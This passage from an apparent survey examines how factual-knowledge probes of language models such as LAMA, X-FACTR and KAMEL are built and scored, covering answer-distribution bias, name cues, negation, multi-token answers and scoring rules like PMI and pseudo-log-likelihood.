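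Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, used Wikidata to build WIKI-UNI, a test in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA, a similar number of facts and the same one-token limit. On average, the top five answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's predictions were nearly as concentrated on the new test, with its top five covering 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. Its P@1 fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

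To find out where these predictions came from, the researchers hid the subject too. Given "____ was born in ____", a model can fill the second blank only from the wording. For more than half of the relations, the probabilities for that blank correlated above 0.6 with the predictions BERT-large made on WIKI-UNI when it could see the subject. Cao and colleagues called this "guided guessing", in which the template makes a few answers likely and the subject shifts the model towards one of them.

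They used the same method to explain why some templates work better than others. They measured how far the answers suggested by a template's wording alone were from LAMA's real distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 12.27 for LAMA's templates, which scored 30.4%, and 10.27 for AutoPrompt's, which scored 40.4%. For the relation between people and the cities they worked in, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0% with a divergence of 19.07, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3% with a divergence of 2.21. The second template may also have scored higher because many people work where they were born.

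Cao and colleagues concluded that masked models are not reliable knowledge bases when queried this way. Their figures support that, but they don't show that BERT had learned nothing. The best constant guess scores 22.0% on LAMA and only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT-large's lead over it grew from 8 points to 15. LAMA's lopsided answers may also not be the only reason P@1 fell. More of the answers in a balanced test are rare, and Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT did worse on objects that were rare in its training text.

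The same study tested two popular ways of helping a model. Putting ten solved examples before the question raised P@1 from 30.4% to 36.2%, but the right answer's rank among words of the same type, such as the right city among other cities, was almost as likely to fall as to rise. The examples mainly helped BERT predict the right type of word. Adding a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia raised P@1 to 41.4%. The gain came from paragraphs that contained the answer, and the score dropped by about two points when the answer was absent.

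### Names that give the answer away

Even with a balanced set of answers, a model can score well by guessing if the question hints at the answer. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT-base for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane. These are sensible guesses from the names, but only the answer for Marais is right. In LAMA as a whole, such guesses raise the score, because most people with Italian-sounding names do speak Italian.

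The researchers used two filters to remove questions. The first drops any fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". It deletes 12% of all the facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second, for questions about people, gives BERT the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following language: ____" for each part of the person's name, with "city" or "country" in place of "language" where the relation requires it. If the true answer is among BERT's top three predictions, the filter drops the question. The researchers called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

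On the Google-RE and T-REx facts together, BERT-base scored 29.2% before filtering, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. On the T-REx facts alone, BERT-base no longer beats a constant guess once facts with helpful names are removed. Zhong and colleagues report 21.8% for BERT-base and 23.8% for the constant guess.

The questions left after filtering were not much harder, at least for a model that couldn't read the names. Poerner and colleagues had built a version of BERT that receives a vector for the entity in place of its name. The vector comes from Wikipedia's text and links and doesn't show the spelling. This version scored 29.1% before filtering and 28.2% after.

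The filtered score is still not a corrected measure of BERT's knowledge, because the filter also discards facts the model may know. It drops the question of who makes the Fiat Multipla only because a right answer wouldn't show that the model knows the fact. Later researchers found that the choice of subjects also biases a benchmark. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier tests for covering only popular subjects or facts already in a knowledge base. From a random sample of more than 3.9 million Wikidata facts, they concluded that those tests had systematically overestimated what models could add to a knowledge base, though they also found that models did well in some areas.

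### Negation and stray words

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models' answers depended on the whole sentence. They inserted "not" into LAMA's questions and compared the answers with the original ones. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ____" and "Birds cannot ____" with "fly", with a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence.

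On T-REx relations with one right answer per subject, BERT-large gave the same first choice with and without the "not" 45% of the time, and ELMo 5.5B 89% of the time. The rankings of the whole vocabulary were also very similar. For most of the data, a sentence and its negation produced more similar rankings than two sentences about different people, such as "Einstein was born in ____" and "Newton was born in ____".

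The researchers suspected that negated sentences are too rare in the training text. So they trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language of 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It memorised about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% right on new ones that followed from them. When they trained it to label sentences as true or false, it reached 100% accuracy. BERT could therefore represent the distinction but had not learned it from filling in blanks.

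Their second test put a misleading word, which they called a misprime, in front of the question. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its score without the misprime was 100%. The table shows how many percentage points the score dropped for T-REx relations with one right answer per subject.

| Word placed before "Munich is located in ____" | Drop |
| --- | --- |
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1 |
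| The right answer for another subject ("Somalia?") | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer BERT had already ranked high ("Prussia?") | 59.9 |
| The same, with 20 neutral sentences in between | 41.2 |

For places of birth, a highly ranked wrong answer lowered BERT-large's score by 99.5 points, nearly everything it had got right. Kassner and Schütze took this as a sign that BERT matches the sentence to similar ones it has seen rather than recalling a fact. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) attributes to Dufter and colleagues a related hypothesis that the model picks the word of the right type that is most similar to the subject.

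I would put less weight on the misprimes than on the negations, if the question is what BERT has learned.

In ordinary writing, a one-word question often comes just before a sentence that repeats the word, so repeating it can be a reasonable prediction for a model trained on text. The negation results are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that a model lacks the positive facts either, because it can have learned where Einstein was born and still ignore the word "not".

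*AutoPrompt* reports the opposite failing, in which BERT keeps its original answer when the text contradicts it. The researchers gave BERT sentences that each stated a fact, then asked for the object of that fact, and BERT got 90.7% right. Then they replaced the true object in each sentence with a random one, so that the Japanese actor Ryo Kase was born in Yorkshire instead of Yokohama. BERT now gave the stated object only 56.4% of the time, while a program trained to extract relations stayed at about 58% on both versions. Much of BERT's success on the true sentences must have come from something other than reading them, possibly stored facts or guesses from names like Ryo Kase.

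### A causal account

By 2022, researchers had found many things that affected the score, and in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried to put them into one framework. They drew a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and found three "backdoor paths". In a backdoor path, a common cause influences both the model and its score, so the two are related for reasons other than the model's ability.

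Common phrasing shapes both a model's training text and the tester's templates. A model whose training text resembles a template has an advantage unrelated to the fact being tested. In one study of 32 relations, BERT-large averaged 39.1% with LAMA's templates, 23.5% with the worst paraphrases and 46.7% with the best. When asked which languages people speak, it scored between 3.9% and 65.4% depending on the wording. The ranking of the study's four models changed with the template in 97% of the relations.

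A second factor is the name used for the subject, which can change a model's answer. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." and Chicago as the capital of "America". When the researchers tried up to five names for each subject, each of the four models kept the same answer for fewer than 40% of the facts.

Third, the choice of facts can affect the score. LAMA's facts match sentences in Wikipedia, which BERT had trained on and GPT-2 had not. To see how much this mattered, Cao and colleagues trained both models further on 99,000 sentences, mixing web text like GPT-2's original training data with the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA in different proportions.

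| Share of LAMA's Wikipedia passages | BERT-large | GPT-2 medium | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 39.1 | 22.6 | 16.5 |
| 0% | 33.1 | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 39.6 | 28.2 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 42.5 | 33.1 | 9.4 |

Training BERT and GPT-2 on the same extra text closed some of the gap between them, so part of BERT's lead came from differences in their training data. More than half of the lead remained. The experiment cannot show how much of the rest is due to the models' design, because the extra text was only 99,000 sentences, very little compared with their original training data.

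As a remedy, the researchers proposed to average over wordings. For a model $m$ and a relation $r$, the quantity they wanted was the performance $E$ that results from choosing $m$, with the wording left to vary as it naturally would:

$$P(E \mid do(M=m), R=r) = \sum_{p}\sum_{x} P(p,x)\,P(E \mid m,r,p,x)$$

Here $p$ is a template and $x$ is a fact with a particular choice of names. Nobody can list every template and name, so they sampled several of each, treated them as equally likely and averaged the results.

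They tested this by ranking eight models 1,000 times, each time on 20 randomly chosen relations. With one random template and name per question, the most common ranking of all eight came up in 5.5% of the runs. With LAMA's own templates and names, the figure was 25.5%, and with averaging it was 68.5%. Averaging therefore makes comparisons more stable. Stable results can still be wrong, though, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the templates share, such as one towards Antarctica.

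### Recall and guesswork in newer models

None of these studies could show whether a model had remembered the fact behind a particular right answer. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned where she was born, or it may have relied on her Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) presented PRISM, a method that sorts examples for a given model into exact recall of a fact, use of a heuristic such as the sound of a name, guesswork, and ordinary continuation of text that involves no particular fact.

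They then examined which parts of the network mattered for each kind. Exact recall depended on middle-layer blocks that process each token's representation separately, as earlier studies had found. For heuristics and guesswork, similar blocks in the late layers were critical at the last token of the prompt. P@1 therefore combines answers that the model produces in different ways, and earlier work on where models store facts may have mixed them up too.

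Models also remain sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and reworded only the wrong answers. The question and the right answer stayed the same, so the change should not affect a model that knows the answer. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the rewording cut accuracy by about 12% for a model with one billion parameters and about 13% for models with three and eight billion. The paper reports the same behaviour in frontier models.

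### What a new scoring rule can fix

The probes that followed LAMA changed how answers are scored, mostly by comparing complete answers or sentences. This helps with only some of the faults above.

Scoring whole sentences does not fix faults in the data. If 72% of the answers are Antarctica, a model that favours Antarctica will do well however its probabilities are added up, and "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat" is as easy to guess from a whole sentence as from a blank. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, scored complete sentences and gave their models five candidate answers for each fact. In one version, the four wrong candidates were random answers to the same relation. In the other, they were similar to the correct answer, such as other major Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. The models appeared to know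 substantially more with the random candidates, because a Persian name was often enough to pick out the one Iranian city. Fixing this requires better data, which is why BEAR's creators balanced their answers.

Problems with wording also remain, because a complete sentence still needs a template, and the model will assign higher probabilities to some templates than to others. Averaging over several templates, as Cao and colleagues proposed, reduces the problem. Insensitivity to "not" is a weakness of the models themselves, so a score built from the same probabilities would have it too.

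The remaining factor is the single-token blank, where the right answer competes with every word in the vocabulary, including words that fit the sentence but don't answer the question. BERT-base scored 0.0% on LAMA's citizenship template, "[X] is [Y] citizen". For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT answered "Danish", an adjective, where LAMA expected the name of a country. When Cao and colleagues put solved examples in front of this question in 2021, BERT-large gained 43 points, and every newly correct answer had changed to the right type of word. Having the model choose from a list of countries would have the same effect.

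A list of candidate answers doesn't by itself require a new scoring rule. ParaRel, for example, uses lists of one-token answers. But cased BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens, "To" and "##go", so a list for a one-token blank has to leave it out. Including it requires a rule for scoring the two tokens together.

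## 2020 to 2022: answers longer than one token

LAMA has a single blank, so it can test only answers that are one token long. Which answers qualify depends on the model. Cased BERT splits about a third of country names into multiple tokens, and RoBERTa splits nearly nine in ten. Wiland and colleagues calculated how many of LAMA's facts they would have to exclude for two models that weren't in the original study. Averaged over the relations, the share is 31.7% for XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual model, and 62.9% for RoBERTa-base.

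The share of questions lost varies widely between relations. RoBERTa-base loses 45% of the questions about official languages, 90% of those about countries' capitals and every question about which instrument a musician plays. The last figure looks too high for words as common as "piano", and the counting method may explain it. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which ranks answer options by log-probability, notes that a leading space changes the number of tokens. RoBERTa's vocabulary has many common words only with a leading space. If the count used words without that space, fewer questions would be lost when the answer comes in the middle of a sentence.

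To compare several models on equal terms, a tester has to keep only the answers that are single tokens for all of them, as Petroni and colleagues did. Adding a model with a new tokenizer can only shorten the list. The remaining answers are mostly frequent words, because tokenizers keep those whole. Kalo and Fichtel point out that the remaining answers to LAMA's geographical questions are often countries or large, well-known cities. BERT did better when the answer was common in its training text, so a test limited to such answers probably makes models look more knowledgeable than they are. The questions also change with the set of models, so scores from tests of different sets can't be compared.

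### Filling several blanks

Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) estimated in *X-FACTR* that more than 75% of the facts in Wikidata involve names of several tokens. Their test covers 46 relations in 23 languages, with up to 1,000 facts for each relation. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits the answer into more than one token for 59% of the English facts and 99% of the Chinese facts.

A masked model can fill several blanks if the tester puts several mask tokens in the sentence. The tester doesn't know in advance how many the answer needs, though, and the predicted tokens have to fit together. The method in *X-FACTR* handles both problems by trial and error:

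1. Put one mask token in the blank, then two, and so on up to a limit, which was five for English and ten for most other languages.
2. Predict the tokens for each number of masks.
3. Hide one predicted token, such as the least certain one, predict it again from the others, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each finished answer, and keep the answer with the highest total.

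For the second step, the researchers compared three procedures. The simplest predicts all the tokens at once, each independently of the others. This can produce nonsense, such as the paper's example "Barack Obama is a United of president by profession", where each word is plausible in its own position. The other two procedures fill one blank at a time, either from left to right or starting with the token the model gives the highest probability, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

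The table shows multilingual BERT's accuracy in percent. The additions in the last three rows apply to the procedure in the second row.

| Procedure | English, all | English, one token | English, several tokens | Chinese, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All blanks at once, no repeats | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Most certain first, then repeats | 13.7 | 19.4 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Total divided by the number of tokens | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
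| Probabilities updated after every change | 12.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Beam search added | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 6.3 |

Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step instead of only the best one. The most elaborate procedure raised accuracy on longer English answers from 5.6% to 11.1%. It recovered facts that the simple procedure missed, such as the capital of India, for which it gave "New Delhi" instead of "Rajasthan". But accuracy on one-token answers fell by more than half, and the overall score dropped.

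The losses came from longer phrases that outscored correct short answers. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ____", the simple procedure gave "Spanish" and the best one gave "his own words". Each extra token adds a negative number to the sum of log-probabilities, but the words in a stock phrase are easy to predict from their neighbours, so the extra tokens lower the sum only slightly. Dividing by the number of tokens favoured long phrases even more, which is probably why it halved the one-token score.

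Length was a large part of the difficulty. When Jiang and colleagues gave the program the correct number of tokens, accuracy rose by 75% in relative terms, averaged across the languages, but stayed below 20%. In a sample of more than 400 errors in English, Spanish and Greek, the most common mistake was repeating part or all of the subject, as in "Malin Reuterwall plays with the Reuterwall team". Other answers were uninformative ("Switzerland is named after him") or of the wrong type, such as a date instead of a language.

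The method is also slow. With updating and beam search, the computation grows with the square of the maximum number of masks, and in proportion to the number of partial answers and the number of repeats. Testing one language took between 20 minutes and two hours on a graphics card of the time. The score also depends on all these settings, which was the reason Petroni and colleagues gave for allowing only one token.

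### Choosing from a list

Jiang and colleagues suggested that limiting the output to the right type of entity could prevent some of these errors. *Multilingual LAMA*, which translated LAMA's T-REx and Google-RE facts into 53 languages, introduced this restriction under the name "typed querying". The model chooses only from the objects that occur with the relation in the data, so the candidates for a birthplace are all places.

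For a candidate $e$ with $l$ tokens, the program puts $l$ mask tokens in the blank and averages the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log p(m_i = e_i \mid t_l)$$

Here $t_l$ is the template with $l$ masks and $m_i$ is the $i$-th of them. The candidate with the highest average wins. All candidates of the same length share one pass through the network, so this method needs far less computation than the search in *X-FACTR*.

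On answers of several tokens, multilingual BERT's P@1, averaged over the languages, rose from 3% with free choice to 17% with a list to choose from. One-token answers also improved. Some of the errors that disappeared had little to do with facts. Multilingual BERT tended to complete "[X] was born in ____" with a year, which is grammatical but wrong when the question is about a city. In French, "in" is "à" before Chypre, "au" before Mexique and "en" before Inde, so a fixed template is ungrammatical with some countries, which puts them at a disadvantage against other words. When native speakers reworded the German templates to draw out the right type of answer, the free-choice score rose only from 18.1% to 20.9%.

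A weakness of the formula is that all the masks stay in place while the model scores each token. If each word of Bandar Seri Begawan, the capital of Brunei, is one token, the model has to give "Seri" a high probability in second place while "Bandar" is still masked. *GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a test of customs in five countries, instead fills in the candidate from left to right, which takes one pass per token. In *X-FACTR*, the updated probability of each token depends on all the other tokens in the answer. The table shows which words are unmasked under each approach when the model scores "Seri".

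| Approach | Context for "Seri" |
| --- | --- |
| All tokens hidden | The capital of Brunei is ____ ____ ____ |
| Earlier tokens restored | The capital of Brunei is Bandar ____ ____ |
| All other tokens restored | The capital of Brunei is Bandar ____ Begawan |

"Seri" is hard to predict in the first row and almost certain in the last, although the model's knowledge of Brunei is the same in all three. The pseudo-log-likelihood is based on the approach in the last row.

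All three approaches also give the model the answer's length. The model scores a three-token candidate in a sentence with room for exactly three tokens, so the score doesn't account for how likely a three-token answer was.

A list of candidate answers also changes what is being tested. The model only has to pick out the right answer, which is easier than producing it, and the difficulty depends on the other candidates. This is a reasonable trade-off in a study of what models have learned, because an open-ended question tests grammar and the ability to guess what kind of answer the tester wants, as well as knowledge of facts.

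### Letting the model write the answer

Causal models can write until they reach the end of an answer, so they don't need a fixed number of blanks. Kalo and Fichtel used this ability in KAMEL, a test of 46,800 questions on 234 Wikidata relations. A program still has to recognise where the answer ends and whether it is right. Kalo and Fichtel dealt with this by few-shot prompting, putting a few solved examples before the question. One example is "What languages does Barack Obama speak? English;Indonesian%". The semicolon separates answers and the percent sign ends the list. After a few such examples, models nearly always followed the format.

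The program splits the output at the semicolons and looks for each part among the correct answers. It also accepts alternative names from Wikidata, such as "USA" for the United States of America. Because about 9% of the questions have several right answers, the score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model gave). Suppose Wikidata lists five languages for Natalie Portman and the model names four, of which three are correct. Precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1 is 67%.

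The best of the five models was OPT-13b, an open causal model from Meta with 13 billion parameters.

| Test | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA, 40 relations | 39.8 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| KAMEL, the same 40 relations | 16.2 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| KAMEL, all 234 relations | 10.9 | 16.3 | 17.6 |

With few-shot prompting, OPT-13b scored 52.9% on LAMA, higher than the 48.6% that BERT-base had reached with optimised prompts. OPT-13b has over a hundred times as many parameters as BERT-base, so this isn't evidence that few-shot prompting is the better method.

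The drop from 52.9% to 24.0% on the same relations shows how much LAMA's choice of facts had raised models' scores. It does not isolate the effect of longer answers, because KAMEL's facts are a random sample of those found in Wikipedia, and many concern obscure people and places. A model may produce "Bandar Seri Begawan" correctly but fail on an obscure village whose name is a single token. OPT-13b scored 0% on shared borders, where most questions are about small municipalities, and 0% on birth years, where its answers were always valid years but were off by 59 years on average.

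KAMEL did not get rid of guessing either. The examples in the prompt come from the same relation as the question, so they show the model which answers are common. OPT-13b scored 93% on animal breeds because most of the animals are racehorses, nearly all of them Thoroughbreds. It scored 92% on continents, where Antarctica is again a frequent answer. A program that always gives the most common training answer scores 9.7% over all the relations, more than half of OPT-13b's score.

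Accepting alternative names raised OPT-13b's score from 16.1% to 17.6%, so requiring an exact match with a single name would have marked some right answers wrong. The larger limitation for comparing models is that the test can't be used on masked models, because they weren't trained to continue a text.

### Ranking answers after a prompt

A causal model can also score a list of candidates without generating text. The tester gives it a prompt such as "The capital of Brunei is", adds each candidate in turn, and reads off the probabilities of the candidate's tokens. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traces this format for multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 in 2020. Safavi and Koutra discuss it and related methods as "statement scoring", and report that it had shown promise on multiple-choice questions but the scores were sensitive to small changes in the text.

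For a prompt $q$ and an answer $a$ made up of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the answer-only score is

$$S(a) = \log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model continues the prompt with exactly those tokens. Researchers worried that it favours short answers, and they use three common corrections:

- The mean per token is $S(a)/n$. GPT-3's developers used it for most of their multiple-choice tests.
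- The mean per character is $S(a)$ divided by the number of characters in the answer.
- The PMI correction is $S(a) - \log p(a \mid u)$, where $u$ is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more probable the question makes the answer.

These rules can pick different answers from the same probabilities. Suppose the candidates for Brunei's capital include Bandar Seri Begawan, whose three tokens have log-probabilities of −6.0, −0.3 and −0.1, and Jakarta, a single token with a log-probability of −4.0. For the PMI correction, suppose also that the two full names have log-probabilities of −9.0 and −3.5 after the neutral prompt "The capital is".

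| Rule | Bandar Seri Begawan | Jakarta | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | −6.4 | −4.0 | Jakarta |
| Mean per token | −2.13 | −4.0 | Bandar Seri Begawan |
| Mean per character | −0.34 | −0.57 | Bandar Seri Begawan |
| PMI | +2.6 | −0.5 | Bandar Seri Begawan |

The sum picks the wrong city mainly because the right one has an improbable first token, "Bandar". The model rarely gives that name much probability in any context, and the sum doesn't correct for this. The name's length has little effect, since its second and third tokens, "Seri" and "Begawan", follow "Bandar" almost automatically and take only 0.4 off the score.

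The mean per token gets the right answer for a poor reason. The two easy tokens pull the average up, but they would do the same if the question were about Peru, so they don't measure what the model knows about Brunei. Jakarta would need a probability of about 12% to win under this rule, although the model gives "Bandar Seri Begawan" as a whole less than 0.2%. *Consistency Without Alignment* notes that the mean replaces a bias toward short options with a bias toward predictable ones.

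*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this overcorrection in a grammar test that compared singular verbs that the tokenizer splits into two tokens with their one-token plurals. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher mean, so the rule determined the result regardless of the sentence.

PMI gets the right answer for a better reason. The question about Brunei makes Bandar Seri Begawan much more likely, and Jakarta slightly less likely, than they would be without the question. Yin and colleagues used a similar correction for masked models. To score "In China, people usually eat food with ____", they subtracted each candidate's score in the same sentence without "In China", so that "knives" would not score higher than "chopsticks" just because it is a more common word.

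### Surface-form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) popularized the PMI correction. The paper points out that a model spreads its probability over every possible string, while the tester offers only a few. One example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Even a model that can answer the question may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, and leave little for "Whirlpool bath". Different wordings of the same idea compete for probability, so the listed one can score lower than a wrong answer that is a common word.

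The same problem can affect factual questions. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". The effect should be smaller for most capitals than for countries with several common names, because a capital such as Kampala has few other names.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, with no solved examples in the prompt. Their neutral prompt was usually the end of the real one, such as "because" for "The bar closed because". They used it because they had found that probabilities with no context at all varied wildly. PMI scored best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the 16 test sets, depending on the model.

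The table shows some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). "Neutral prompt only" means choosing the answer that is most probable when the question is left out.

| Test | Chance | Neutral prompt only | Sum | Mean per token | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
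| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, PMI beats the sum by almost 25 points, but the third column suggests that some of this gain comes from how the test's options are worded. The answer that sounds most likely without the question is right only 10.6% of the time, well below chance, so the wrong options tend to sound more natural than the right ones. A rule that penalises natural-sounding answers would then gain points even if the model didn't use the question. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the natural-sounding answer is right more often than chance, and PMI does worse than the sum. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, so the wording of the options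 can't explain all of PMI's advantage.

The researchers flipped COPA to isolate the competition between wordings. In the original test, the model chooses whether "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM" better completes "The bar closed because". In the flipped version, the model reads "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the score is the log-probability of "the bar closed" after each. Both options are now scored on the same words, so neither can gain from its wording. Changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but left it at about −12 in the flipped one.

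Holtzman and colleagues concluded that surface-form competition was the main reason for the poor results of the sum and the mean. That example supports their conclusion more convincingly than the overall scores do. If competition lowered the sum's accuracy, flipping the test should have raised it, but accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. The largest GPT-3 went from 85.2% to 83.6%, compared with the 89.2% that PMI reached on the original test. The flipped sentences may be less natural, which could hide some of the benefit. PMI may also work largely because it corrects for how common an answer is, whether or not the answer has synonyms.

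The same reasoning may explain why the mean per token often works better than the sum. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies whose tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in an answer should roughly track how improbable the answer is in general. Dividing by that number would then be a crude version of the correction PMI makes with a second pass through the model.

### Which rule benchmarks use

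By 2024, published scores for the same model on the same test differed widely. Gu and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, found scores for Llama 2 13B on ARC-Challenge ranging from 48.8% to 67.6%. The sources used different numbers of examples, question formats and scoring rules, and some did not fully document them. The OLMES standard fixes all of these choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers tested all four scoring rules on 15 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters to decide which to use.

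| Rule | Benchmarks | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | BoolQ, WinoGrande | The answers are "yes" and "no", or the scored text is the same for both options |
| Mean per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa, MMLU | Best or close to best scores, without a second pass |
| PMI | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | The answers often contain unexpected words |

The standard does not use the mean per token for any benchmark. PMI gave the best score for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, as did the mean per character on HellaSwag. On MMLU, a large exam in 57 subjects, PMI gave the best score slightly more often, but the standard uses the mean per character because it takes less computation. On average, the chosen rule scored within about a point of the best rule for each model.

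The rule that gives the highest accuracy isn't always the best measurement. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, using the mean per character slightly raised some models' scores. Gu and colleagues attribute this to "yes" having one more letter than "no", and they rightly ignored it. Such accidents are harder to spot when the answers are whole phrases. Normalising can also lower scores. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports that dividing by the number of bytes unexpectedly did so for most models in a case where answer lengths differed slightly.

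OLMES also tests each model in a second format, in which the prompt labels the options with letters and the model predicts a letter. Every answer is then one token long, so answer length no longer affects the score. Weak models score near chance in this format, while strong ones do much better than with ranked answers, so OLMES keeps the higher of the two scores.

Later work has kept this mixture. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) normalizes scores by character count or PMI, following OLMES's choice for each task. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a larger suite, OlmoBaseEval, with 43 tasks and separate parts for small experiments and full-scale training. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses that suite and labels most multiple-choice results "MC", but it labels HellaSwag and WinoGrande "RC", for the format in which the model ranks the candidate texts.

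In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic comparison so far. They object that OLMES chose its rules by convention and by the accuracy they produced. They instead judge an evaluation set-up by whether scores rise steadily as a model trains, whether they are clearly above chance, and whether the ranking of models stays stable from one checkpoint to the next. They applied these criteria to 26 two-billion-parameter models in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, comparing set-ups that differed in only one choice.

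The mean per character narrowly beat the plain sum and PMI, winning 55% of its comparisons. PMI was the best of the three at separating models from chance, with a win rate of 66%, but the worst at showing steady progress, with 18%. For three larger models, with seven to nine billion parameters, PMI's win rate on separation from chance fell to 17%. Qian and colleagues treat the differences between small and large models as suggestive because they tested only three large ones. They also point out that a set-up can meet all their criteria and still measure something narrow. Their results are a reason not to adopt PMI by default, but they don't show that characters are the right unit for factual knowledge.

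Unlike a mean per token, a mean per character corrects for an answer's length the same way in every model, because "Togo" has four letters however a tokenizer splits it. For the same reason, *Byte Language Models* (2026) divides a model's total loss on a text by the number of bytes. Bytes and characters give the same result for most English names, since each letter takes one byte, but a character in Khmer typically takes three, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out. Dividing by bytes instead of characters therefore shrinks the scores of all Khmer names by about the same factor, which makes little difference to their ranking among themselves but would favour them in a list that mixes scripts.

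## Scoring a whole sentence with a masked model

The chain rule can't combine a masked model's predictions for single tokens into a score for a whole sentence. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), which BEAR later used so that it could give masked and causal models the same test.

### One mask at a time

Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, gave the account of PLL that most later work follows. To score a sentence, a program makes one copy of it for each token, masks a different token in each copy, and has the model predict that token from all the others. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the true tokens:

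$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{|W|} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

Here $W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence $W$ with its $t$-th token masked. The table compares a true sentence with a false one using made-up probabilities, again counting each word as one token.

| Masked word | "Uganda's capital is Kampala" | "Uganda's capital is Nairobi" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uganda's | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| capital | 0.80 | 0.80 |
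| is | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kampala or Nairobi | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| PLL | −2.23 | −8.15 |

Swapping the last word changes only the last term of a causal model's score. In the PLL, it also changes the term for "Uganda's", because the masked model predicts that word from a context that includes the city. The false answer therefore lowers both terms.

The idea predates the work of Salazar and colleagues. Earlier in 2019, Alex Wang and Kyunghyun Cho had suggested ranking sentences by a similar sum of BERT's raw scores but had not tested it. Joongbo Shin and colleagues had trained small masked models from scratch and used masked log-probabilities to choose between speech transcripts. Salazar and colleagues applied the idea to large, pretrained models and connected it to older work in statistics.

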